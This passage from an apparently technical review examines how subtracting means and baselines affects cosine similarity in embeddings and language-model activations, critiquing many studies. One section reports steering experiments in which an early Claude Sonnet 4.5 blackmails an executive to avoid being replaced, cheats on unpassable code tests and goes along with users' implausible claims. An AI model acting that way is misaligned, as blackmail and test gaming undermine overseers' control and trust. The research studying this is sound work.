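Scores on analogy questions improved least, by 0.5 points for word2vec and 0.3 for GloVe. An example of such a question is "Houston is to Texas as Chicago is to what?" The standard method starts by subtracting one word's vector from another's, which already cancels the mean. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this is why the gain was small.

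They also trained neural networks to classify texts, with an extra layer that could learn to subtract a fixed vector from every word vector. If a network learns to correct for the mean, the vector it learns from the original data should equal the mean plus the vector it learns from the processed data. The vectors on each side of this equation had an average cosine of 0.66, which is high for 300 dimensions. A classifier can thus partly learn to subtract the mean, whereas cosine similarity has no learned step that could correct for it.

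### Separating the mean from the components

Some researchers now cite All-but-the-Top only for its first step. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), for example, follows it in subtracting the mean before computing cosines. That paper also compares the anisotropy of six recent language models and finds about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model.

In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) tested the two steps separately on text embedding models, which turn a sentence or passage into one vector for uses such as search and classification. Nearly all of these models produce vectors of length 1, so the length of the mean equals the mean-norm ratio. The researchers estimated each model's mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and scored five models on 333 to 462 tasks each from MMTEB, a large multilingual collection of tests.

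The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points. After each operation, the researchers rescaled the vectors to length 1.

| Model | Length of mean | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, first component removed | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
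| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

In four of the models, subtracting the mean produced nearly all of the improvement, and removing the first component as well changed the score by at most 0.05 points. In Snowflake-m, each step produced about half of the improvement. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Whitening made every model's score worse, which fits the earlier concern that it enlarges weak directions along with any noise in them.

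Subtracting the mean without rescaling changed the scores by only −0.14 to +0.07 points. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the difference that rescaling made must come from tasks that use the vectors in other ways, such as by training a classifier on them. A classifier may do worse because centered vectors are shorter, about half as long in e5-large-instruct. The average scores therefore don't measure how much the subtraction improved the cosines.

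Ren and colleagues also tested 38 models with a variant that removes each vector's whole component along the mean's direction, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Classification clearly improved in 29 models and clearly worsened in none, and the benefit tended to be greater in models with longer means (correlation 0.72). However, the researchers acknowledge that they added models with long means after noticing this pattern, so the benefit would probably be less common among embedding models in general.

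Results on search were less consistent, with clear improvements in 22 models and clear declines in four. Five models from one company, Snowflake, accounted for about 80% of the total gain by one of the paper's measures. Two of the four declines were in sentence-T5 models whose mean vectors are longer than 0.8, so removing a large shared component does not always help.

In a few models, the choice between subtracting the mean and removing its direction determined whether search improved. With potion-multilingual-128M, subtraction clearly made search worse, while removing the direction made it better. Ren and colleagues show mathematically that an error in the estimated length of the mean affects subtraction but largely cancels when the direction is removed. But with 100,000 sentences, random error in the mean is only about 0.003, which is probably too small to explain the result. A likelier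 explanation is that search queries and documents contain more or less of the shared component than Wikipedia sentences do, and subtracting a fixed amount leaves this difference in place.

The mean can also depend on the prompt. For e5-large-instruct, the mean of English sentences had a cosine of 0.97 with the mean over ten languages, but only 0.87 with the mean of sentences that followed an instruction to classify them. Subtracting a mean computed without the prompt would therefore leave part of the prompt's contribution in the vectors.

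### A few coordinates that dominate the cosine

Developers train text embedding models to give useful similarities. They do not train ordinary language models for this, and there mean-centering can fail. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found out why by splitting the cosine into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(‖u‖ ‖v‖) + … + u_d v_d/(‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four early transformers (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). Each model's activations have 768 coordinates, so each coordinate would supply 0.13% of the average cosine if all contributed equally. The table shows one late layer of each model, with layers numbered 1 to 12.

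| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | Variance in cosines explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

For the last column, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three coordinates, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the original ones. The low values mean that removing these coordinates changed which pairs looked similar. With word2vec vectors, the recomputed cosines still explained 99% of the variance in the original ones.

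A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity because it is large for every token or because it varies a lot between tokens, and centering corrects only the first problem. Suppose one coordinate is exactly 100 for every token, while the other 767 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The large coordinate raises all the cosines, and subtracting the mean removes it completely.

If the large coordinate instead has a standard deviation of 20, centering brings its average to 0 but leaves its variance at 400. The other 767 coordinates have a combined variance of only 192, so this one coordinate still makes up about two thirds of the average squared length. Two tokens that are both 20 above the average on this coordinate would typically have a cosine of about 0.68, even if they were otherwise unrelated. If one were 20 above and the other 20 below, the cosine would typically be about −0.68.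 After standardization, this coordinate would count no more than any other.

A few coordinates can dominate Euclidean distance too, as Timkey and van Schijndel found similar results when they repeated their analysis with it. Checking the raw distances is therefore a good way to tell whether centering created a pattern, but not whether the pattern involves more than a few coordinates.

They then compared the corrections using four sets of human ratings, with 4,577 pairs of words in total. Because the raters saw words without context, the researchers represented each word by averaging its activations over 200 to 500 sentences. The four corrections had different results:

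- Standardization worked best, improving the match with human ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT.
- Subtracting only the mean helped substantially in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary the most.
- All-but-the-Top, with seven components removed, generally helped but left a poor match in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In GPT-2's final layer, no number of removed components helped significantly.
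- Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardization or All-but-the-Top.

After standardization, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better. Earlier studies had found that the last layers match human judgements poorly, and some took this to mean that these layers specialize in predicting words and lose other information. But the later layers still contained information about word meaning, and a few coordinates had kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

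Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models rely on these coordinates by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted words changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, where dominant coordinates often mattered more than a typical coordinate, but their effect was still far smaller than their share of the cosine.

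Many of these coordinates respond to periods or to the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens in other positions. A sample that mixes first tokens, periods and ordinary words can therefore split into groups for reasons unrelated to meaning.

The LessWrong study used only mean-centering and found its groups in GPT-2's last layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel found that mean-centering alone fails. A few high-variance coordinates could have produced the division between abstract and concrete topics. These coordinates may vary less in the LessWrong study, because all 20 activations come from the same word, "is", in similar positions. Repeating the comparison without them would show whether they produced the division.

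### Cluster means, and disagreement about why removal helps

Rajaee and Pilehvar found that correcting each cluster of activations separately works better than applying one correction to all of them. They tested this on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The global method in the table is All-but-the-Top, and the cluster method applies the same steps within each cluster. The scores are rank correlations with the human ratings in one of seven datasets.

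| Model | No correction | Global method | Cluster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BERT | 47.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa | 56.0 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

Across the seven datasets and three models, the cluster method outscored the global method in 20 of 21 comparisons, though most of the gain came from the global correction. The researchers tuned the settings of both methods on a separate part of one dataset, and the cluster method has an extra setting to tune. Like Mu and Viswanath, they did not test the means and the components separately.

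Rajaee and Pilehvar attribute the gains to greater isotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff object that isotropy doesn't depend on the mean, so improvements from subtracting a mean probably have another cause. To test whether isotropy itself is beneficial, they also trained three BERT-like models on nine tasks with a penalty that made activations more or less isotropic. Making the activations less isotropic improved the average score for 21 of the 27 model-task pairs, mostly by less than one point.

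This result counts against the idea that isotropy is generally good for a model. It is weaker evidence about cosines, because the models could adjust to the new geometry as they trained. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) cites research suggesting that higher anisotropy may help group texts by meaning, and that reducing it does not help on every language task.

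*PromptBERT* (2022) proposes a different cause. The paper tested sentence representations made by averaging token embeddings before any layer of the model had processed them. It argues that these embeddings partly reflect a token's frequency, whether it has capital letters, and whether it is a whole word or a fragment. Leaving out some of the affected tokens, such as very frequent ones and punctuation, raised the match with human ratings by 7 to 12 points in three models. Only one of the three had highly anisotropic token embeddings, so anisotropy cannot explain all the gains. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius cite a similar finding, that leaving out the 34 most frequent tokens before averaging greatly improves the match.

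These results are compatible if the benefit depends on what information the correction removes. The leading components of word vectors reflect word frequency, and those of punctuation clusters reflect sentence structure. Rajaee and Pilehvar tested the link to sentence structure with 200 groups of six sentences that shared a structure but not a meaning. After they removed the components, fewer of the nearest neighbors of a comma or period came from sentences with the same structure. People who rate sentences for meaning ignore structure and frequency, so removing that information helps match their ratings.

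### Subtracting what a pair has in common

In some tests, researchers know what the two items share and can subtract exactly that. *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) does this for ratings that depend on a condition. For example, one sentence describes a tennis player in an orange dress and another describes a tennis player in a gray uniform. People rated the pair 1 out of 5 for "color of the dress" and 5 out of 5 for "name of the game".

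The researchers gave an embedding model the condition as input, with one of the two sentences in the instruction. They repeated this with the other sentence, then subtracted the embedding of the condition alone from both results. They also tried the reverse, with the sentence as input and the condition in the instruction. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings on 851 test items.

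| Model | Condition as input, before | After | Sentence as input, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 33.85 | 37.61 | 22.07 | 16.98 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 18.32 | 20.44 | 11.89 | 19.54 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 16.58 | 20.40 | 7.16 | 7.16 |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 6.07 | 15.37 | 3.77 | 11.08 |

When the condition, such as "color of the dress", was the input, subtraction helped every model. Both embeddings represent that phrase and differ only in what the sentences add to it. Subtracting the phrase's own embedding leaves mostly that added information, such as whether the dress is orange or gray. The mean of the two embeddings would not work as a baseline, because it would give every pair a cosine of −1.

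Zhang and colleagues write that subtraction improves performance in all settings, but when the sentence was the input, NV-Embed-v2 got worse and gte-Qwen2-7B did not change. The baseline matches the vectors less well in that setup. For example, the embedding of a tennis scene may contain little of the embedding of "color of the dress". Subtracting the dress embedding from the embeddings of two such scenes would then add the same unwanted component, with a minus sign, to both.

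The paper attributes the gains partly to greater isotropy, which rose slightly in every model. Rudman and Eickhoff's objection also applies here, and removing the shared phrase is a simpler explanation of the gains.

The best correlation after subtraction was 37.61. When Zhang and colleagues used human ratings to train a linear map from the NV-Embed-v2 vectors to 512 dimensions, the correlation on the test items rose to 73.55. The embeddings therefore contained information about the ratings that the angles between them did not fully reflect, even after subtraction.

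Translations provide another external check, because they should have nearly the same meaning as the original. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compares sentences with their translations and with unrelated sentences in the same language, using embeddings from language models without further training. The average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) to a translation was 86% of the distance to an unrelated sentence, so language affected the embeddings almost as much as meaning did. To find the directions that represent language, the authors average the vectors of one sentence in several languages and subtract that average from each vector. This baseline contains the meaning, and the authors want to remove the remainder from other vectors.

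### Text length as a hidden cause of similarity

Translations often differ in their number of tokens, which can affect the cosine by itself. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, examined the common practice of averaging all the token vectors in a text and comparing the averages. Suppose each token vector is a shared part μ plus an unrelated individual part. Averaging n tokens keeps μ at full length but divides the squared length of the individual part by n. If ρ is the squared length of a token's individual part divided by that of μ, two unrelated texts with m and n tokens have an expected cosine of about:

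cos ≈ 1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) √(1 + ρ/n))

Mitra and Kumar checked this with random vectors for which ρ is about 41. With this ρ, the formula gives two unrelated texts a cosine of 0.20 if each has 10 tokens, 0.71 if each has 100, and 0.96 if each has 1,000.

The effect is greatest when the shared part is about as large as what remains of the individual part after averaging. Without a shared part, the cosine stays near 0 at any text length. If the shared part is much larger than the individual parts, the cosine is close to 1 even for short texts. The paper describes the effect as growing with anisotropy, but the effect shrinks again when the shared part becomes much larger than the individual parts.

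To test the effect on real models, Mitra and Kumar used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier research had suggested that language models for code represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. For each problem, they calculated how much more similar the Python solution was to the others than the others were to one another. The ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's, in tokens, explained 52 to 75% of the variance in this measure across four models. Differences in code structure and the share of common tokens explained almost no additional variance.

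This shows that the measure depends heavily on length, but not that length made Python look central. Python solutions had the fewest tokens on average, and the formula gives shorter texts lower cosines, so the length effect should make Python look less similar to the other languages. The same objection applies to the paper's suggestion that English looks central because it needs fewer tokens than other languages.

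In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in the cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. Mitra and Kumar recommend applying CKA to the individual tokens instead, which requires no averaging. With CKA, length explained less than 1% of the variance for both languages. For the code measure in one model, using CKA reduced the variance explained by length from 72% to 13% and reversed the sign of the relationship.

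Mitra and Kumar report a CKA of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B and interpret it as real convergence between the languages. Their calculation includes only tokens that appear in both texts, sometimes as few as three, so it leaves out much of the content. The formula they print also omits the centering step, and without centering, a large shared component alone can bring CKA close to 1, as in the earlier example of two unrelated groupings. If their code also omits centering, the 0.9997 could come mostly from the shared component.

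They suggest that reducing anisotropy would also weaken the length effect, but do not test this. In their model, subtracting μ would remove the effect for unrelated texts, whose expected cosine would be 0 at any length. Longer texts on the same topic would still look more similar, because averaging over more tokens leaves less noise. For example, if two texts share a topic component with a squared length of 1, and each token's individual part has a squared length of 10, the cosine between the averages after subtracting μ is 0.50 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.91 for texts of 100.

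Text length can also affect the cosine when researchers use a single token instead of an average. Using CLIP, a model that links images and text, Mitra and Kumar compared captions of different lengths with one fixed image of random noise. Length explained 21% of the variance in the cosine when they used the caption's final token, and less than 1% when they averaged the tokens. The safest control is to compare texts with equal numbers of tokens.

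## Geometry observed in large language models

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) subtracted averages to find out what the averages contain, whereas researchers usually subtract an average just to discard it. They averaged the activations of sentences that share a grammatical structure or a meaning, subtracted this average from another sentence's activations, and measured which of that sentence's similarities disappeared.

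### Removing the average of matched sentences

The researchers mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They used 2,098 English sentences of 6 to 10 words, spread over 96 templates, each a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share a template. They also had other language models paraphrase each sentence using a different structure and translate it into six languages.

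The syntactic centroid of a sentence is the average activation of other sentences with the same template but unrelated meanings, which should largely cancel out in the average. The semantic centroid is the average activation of the six translations, leaving out the English sentence and its paraphrase. The researchers removed a centroid from an activation by subtracting the activation's whole component along the centroid's direction, as Ren and colleagues did with the mean.

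They did not subtract the centroid itself because this can create similarity. When they subtracted the vector of a sentence's Spanish translation from both the sentence and its paraphrase, the two looked more alike. They attribute this to layers where the Spanish vector has little in common with either English one, so subtracting it adds the same new component to both. For example, if three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the third from the first two gives those two a cosine of 0.5. Diedrichsen and colleagues found the same kind of error when they subtracted a noisy control average from simulated brain data.

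Each original sentence has a partner, which is either a new sentence with the same template or a paraphrase. The similarity score measures whether partners have corresponding neighbors. If B is the nearest neighbor of A among the original sentences, the score is high when B's partner is also among the closest neighbors of A's partner. A score of 1 means that nearest neighbors always correspond, and randomly matched partners score about 0.

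For partners with the same template, the score was above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens. It was lower, but still above 0.4, when they averaged those vectors, which discards word order. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones, and fell again at the last layer. Removing the syntactic centroid eliminated much of the similarity between sentences with the same template, and removing the semantic centroid did the same for paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers.

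As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the centroid of a randomly chosen template or sentence. This usually lowered the similarity less than removing the matching centroid did, so the matching centroids contain information specific to a structure or a meaning. But in the middle layers, removing mismatched syntactic centroids also had a strong effect, which they do not explain.

The shared component is a possible explanation. The paper describes subtracting a global mean for some later tests but not for these scores. Without that step, every centroid contains the component that all sentences share, so removing any centroid also removes much of that component. The authors argue that a shared component cannot affect their score because shifting all points together leaves distances unchanged. However, they scale each activation to length 1 before measuring distances, and the squared distance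 between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Their neighbors are therefore the same as neighbors by cosine, which depend on the origin. Repeating the control after subtracting the global mean would test this explanation.

In two further tests, the researchers did subtract the global mean first, and mismatched centroids had little effect. One test trained a classifier to identify a sentence's template. The other checked whether a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three paraphrases with the highest cosine similarity to that sentence. The table shows the score at the best layer.

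| Centroid removed | Template identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Matching syntactic | 10% | 90% |
| Random syntactic | 81% | 85% |
| Matching semantic | 85% | 66% |
| Random semantic | 85% | 83% |

The drop to 10% partly follows from the procedure. The classifier was trained on unaltered sentences, but each test sentence had its own template's direction removed, and that direction is the main evidence for the right answer. Removing a random template's direction mostly takes away evidence for a wrong answer. The result still shows that a template's average captures something that carries over to new sentences, because no test sentence was part of the average removed from it.

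Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes syntax and meaning partly separately, and that syntax is more independent. Removing semantic centroids hardly changed the similarity of sentences with the same template, while removing syntactic centroids noticeably lowered the similarity of paraphrases. In the table, however, removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases easier to find, as it also did in two smaller models, Qwen2-7B (from 91% to 92%) and Gemma 3 12B (from 55% to 64%). The tests differ in both the similarity measure and the use of the global mean, so the difference between syntax and meaning may depend on the method.

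After the global mean is subtracted, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of an activation's squared length. The syntactic part is larger in the early layers and the semantic part in the middle ones.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

The largest descriptive study that uses a subtracted mean is by Sofroniew and colleagues, who extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

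They then subtracted the mean across emotions and removed the main directions of neutral text, though their qualitative findings hold without the second step. Every emotion had the same topics, so subtracting the mean also cancels the topics' average contribution.

Related emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors. K-means with ten clusters grouped the emotions into recognizable families, such as joy and excitement, or anger and hostility. The first principal component explained about 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Its correlation with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) was 0.81 across the 45 emotions that had ratings. The second component explained about 15% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal (how intense an emotion is).

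Most of this structure does not depend on subtracting the mean across emotions. The clusters and axes would be the same without the subtraction, because k-means uses distances and principal component analysis centers the vectors anyway, but the cosines would change. Joy and sadness had a negative cosine after the subtraction, meaning they differ from the average emotion in opposing ways. With 171 vectors of equal length, centering only forces the average cosine down to −0.006, so it cannot explain strongly negative values by itself. The choice of baseline probably still matters, since joy and sadness had a positive cosine when Park subtracted the mean of a whole vocabulary, although he studied another model's output embeddings.

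Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the geometry surprising, and expect that a simple text embedding model would show something similar on the same stories. They present it as a check that the vectors are meaningful. Their tests on other text are stronger evidence. In one, a user reported taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the dose was changed from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, activations in the later layers aligned more with the "terrified" vector. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the result.

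The researchers also extracted two sets of emotion vectors from dialogues, one for the person speaking and one for the other person. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, but the table of cosines among the 171 emotions was very similar in both sets. Two sets of vectors can therefore have similar cosine tables without using the same directions, even within one model.

### What happened when the researchers added the vectors

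Steering experiments test whether the vectors affect the model's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues express steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

They first asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with higher scores (0.71), and activation of the "hostile" vector with lower scores (−0.74). Adding the blissful vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the scores predicted well how adding that vector would change them (correlation 0.85).

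Two other experiments examined misbehavior. In the first, an AI assistant at a fictional company learned that it would be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. In the second, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass, and the researchers counted how often it cheated.

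| Behavior | Adding "desperate" | Subtracting "desperate" | Adding "calm" | Subtracting "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, strength 0.05 (22% without steering) | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on code tests, strength 0.1 | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also made the model more likely to go along with implausible claims, such as a user's belief that their paintings predict the future. Subtracting these vectors reduced this tendency but made the replies harsher.

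These large effects are good evidence that the vectors affect the model's behavior, but the effects do not follow from the angles between the vectors. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, although vectors for emotions of opposite valence have negative cosines. Adding the anger vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate declined. At high strengths, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

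The baseline also affects what subtracting a vector does. The calm vector points from the average emotion toward calm, so subtracting it moves the activation toward the average emotion rather than a neutral state. Most of the listed emotions are unpleasant, which may be part of why the model became so agitated. These experiments support the vectors as extracted, but they do not compare the emotion mean with other baselines.

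### A replication in an open model

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Adam Hollowell repeated the descriptive part of the study using Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that has not had chatbot training. He used the same 171 emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories following the same design, plus 500 neutral dialogues. He chose layer 31 of 46 in advance because it is two-thirds of the way through the model.

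The table compares his results with the original ones. The last column shows a control in which he replaced the activations with Gemma's token embeddings, which no layer has processed. Figures in parentheses are from vectors that still contain the main directions of neutral text.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 | Gemma, token embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | 26–27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
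| Variance on second component | 14–15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 (0.68) | 0.48 (0.38) |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 (0.62) | 0.18 (0.28) |

The correlations with human ratings are unlikely to be due to chance, since Hollowell shuffled the labels 5,000 times and neither correlation ever reached its observed value. The estimates are imprecise, however, because they are based on only 45 rated emotions. The 95% interval is 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.72 could be due to sampling.

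The ten clusters are less stable. Hollowell ran k-means from 50 random starting points and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged 0.686 between pairs of runs and 0.660 between the runs and Claude's published clusters, so Gemma's groupings differ from Claude's only slightly more than they differ from each other. Joy, anger and fear had the most stable clusters. "Infatuated", "paranoid" and "bored" were among the emotions that changed clusters most often.

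Much of the geometry was already present in the token embeddings. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 there and 0.987 at layer 31, and the full table of cosines had a similarity of 0.882 to the table at layer 31. The names of the emotions cannot explain this, because none of the 300 stories sampled contained the name of its own emotion. Claude must have used similar vocabulary in stories about related emotions. The close match in variance between Claude and Gemma is also weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging word vectors gives similar values. The main exception is arousal, whose correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.67, so the layers add something that the vocabulary alone does not.

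Removing the neutral directions changed little at layer 31, which agrees with the remark by Sofroniew and colleagues. It removed 18% of the variance among the emotion vectors and raised the correlations for both valence and arousal by 0.04 to 0.05. In the token embeddings, it raised the correlation for valence but lowered the one for arousal, so this step can discard relevant information along with the noise.

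Hollowell also tested whether the geometry appears in ordinary text. He scored how strongly each token activated each emotion vector and correlated the scores for every pair of emotions. These correlations closely matched the cosines between the vectors (r = 0.907). But much of this match is automatic, because if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' scores would equal their cosine, whatever the vectors represented. Random vectors with the same cosines would be a useful comparison.

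Hollowell gave Gemma 12 short scenarios, each written to suggest one emotion, and measured the dot product of its activations with all 171 emotion vectors. The intended emotion never ranked first. Each vector's scores had a large constant offset, as one would expect if the activations share a large component m, which adds m · v to every score for a vector v. After he subtracted each vector's average score over the 12 scenarios, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 every time. Hollowell does not count this as a result because he chose the correction after the first attempt failed. The test does show that subtracting a mean from the emotion vectors leaves the shared component in any activation compared with them.

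### How the list of emotions affects the axes

Hollowell does not count the arousal axis as replicated, despite the correlation of 0.67. When he computed the principal components from only the 45 rated emotions, the second component no longer matched arousal. He then drew random sets of 27 emotions, the same number as in a study by Sun and coworkers that found no single component for arousal. In two out of three sets, the second component was not the best match for arousal, and its median correlation fell to 0.43.

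The second and third components explain similar amounts of variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, which makes their directions sensitive to the choice of emotions. Across all 171 emotions, the scores on the two components are uncorrelated. In a random set of 45, they would typically have a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative. If the two variances stayed the same, a correlation of that size would rotate the axes by about 30 degrees within their plane. In practice, the variances would also change.

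The information about arousal remains when the axes rotate. At layer 31, the best combination of the second and third components matches the ratings better than the second alone (0.75 compared with 0.67). Comparing the whole plane would therefore be more reliable than comparing a numbered component. Another option is to compute the axes once from a large list and keep them fixed, as Hollowell did for his main result.

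The list also affects which emotions appear negative. In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative side of the valence axis. To test whether this comes from the model or the list, Hollowell used human valence ratings, available for 161 of the emotions, to predict their positions. Of these, 101 fall on the negative side according to the ratings and 88 do in Gemma. The typical prediction error showed no negative bias, so he attributes the negative majority to the list.

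This explains the lopsided count, but the test cannot detect an overall negative bias in Gemma. Subtracting the mean across emotions removes any shift they all share, and an ordinary regression then makes the prediction errors average zero. Zero on the valence axis is the average of the listed emotions rather than a neutral feeling. Detecting an overall bias would require comparing emotional text with neutral text before subtracting the emotion mean.

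The lengths of the vectors may also reflect which emotions were on the list. Vectors for pleasant emotions tended to be longer (correlation 0.41 with the valence axis), and the shortest were for general distress, such as "troubled" and "upset". Hollowell interprets length as reflecting how the model scales its representations. But only 48 of the 171 emotions are in his three clearly positive clusters, so the mean is closer to the unpleasant emotions, which makes their vectors shorter, as in the earlier example of unequal groups. Recomputing the lengths from a balanced list would distinguish between the two explanations.

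### Other models and other procedures

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 21 emotions in 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models came from six families, each with one version before and one after chatbot training. Jeong recorded activations at the last token of short passages about each emotion, subtracted the mean over the 21 emotions, and calculated rank correlations between the models' tables of cosines between emotions. Among the chatbot versions of five families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

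This agreement is strong, but all the models processed the same passages. If the wording of those passages shapes the geometry, as it did in Hollowell's embedding control, different models could look more alike than they are. Running the same control on Jeong's passages would show how much of the agreement comes from the text.

For each model, Jeong chose the layer with the lowest average cosine between the centered emotion vectors, which he took to be the layer where the emotions were most separated. But any 21 centered vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −0.05, which is also the lowest possible value. The rule therefore mostly selects a layer where the vectors have similar lengths, however well the emotions separate. His finding that related models have their best layer at a similar depth may also reflect vector lengths rather than how well the emotions separate.

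Gemma 3 1B before chatbot training, the smallest model in the sixth family, had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with every other model. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.997, and Jeong advises treating comparisons as unreliable when this value exceeds 0.95. He also points out that subtracting a baseline from the cosines or rescaling them does not change a table's correlation with another table. The chatbot version had an average cosine of 0.982 but still reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the five other families, so a large shared component does not fully explain the low correlation. A few coordinates with high variance could also be responsible.

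Jeong compared two methods of extracting emotion vectors from text that a model generates itself. The methods differed in eight respects, including the prompts, the token position, the layer and the baseline, which was neutral text in one and the mean over emotions in the other. The two tables of cosines had almost no rank correlation (0.019 in Mistral 7B and 0.033 in Llama 3.1 8B).

He changed all eight settings together, so the result does not show how much the baseline matters. Switching from the emotion mean to a neutral baseline adds the same vector to every emotion vector. If the centered emotion vectors have similar lengths and are roughly perpendicular to this added vector, the order of the cosines barely changes. The different layers and token positions seem at least as likely as the baseline to have caused the result.

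The procedure may also be too noisy to support strong conclusions. Changing only the numerical precision, from 16 to 8 bits, reduced the rank correlation to 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. One version generated ten stories from each of five templates while always choosing the most probable next token, so each template would normally produce the same story ten times. The paper describes one of the two setups inconsistently. According to one passage, it is identical to the 8-bit run, but then comparing the setups should have given the same correlation as comparing the precisions. Changing one setting at a time, with more varied stories, would give a clearer answer.

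*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used the same 171 emotions with two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. For each emotion, each model read nine stories it had written and nine the other had written. The paper's published formula does not subtract the mean across emotions. This omission should not affect the main results, because principal component analysis and CKA both center the emotion vectors. It would matter for cosines between emotion vectors or for steering, but the paper reports neither.

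The highest correlation between the first component and human valence ratings was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Each is the best value among about 30 to 40 layers, so it is somewhat higher than would be expected from a layer chosen in advance. In Apertus, the correlation was weak until about layer 20 and then stayed high. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 16 and fell to 0.14 at layer 17, although the overall arrangement of the emotions, as measured by CKA, remained similar. The later layers may still represent valence, but along a component other than the first. Checking several components together would show whether they do.

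The correlation between arousal and the second component depended on which model had written the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma with Gemma's stories. The authors suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. The effect appeared in both models, so it probably comes from the stories rather than from either model's familiarity with its own writing.

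## Steering experiments

A table of cosines describes how activations are arranged, but not whether the arrangement affects what the model does. Steering tests this by adding a vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activation h:

h′ = h + λv

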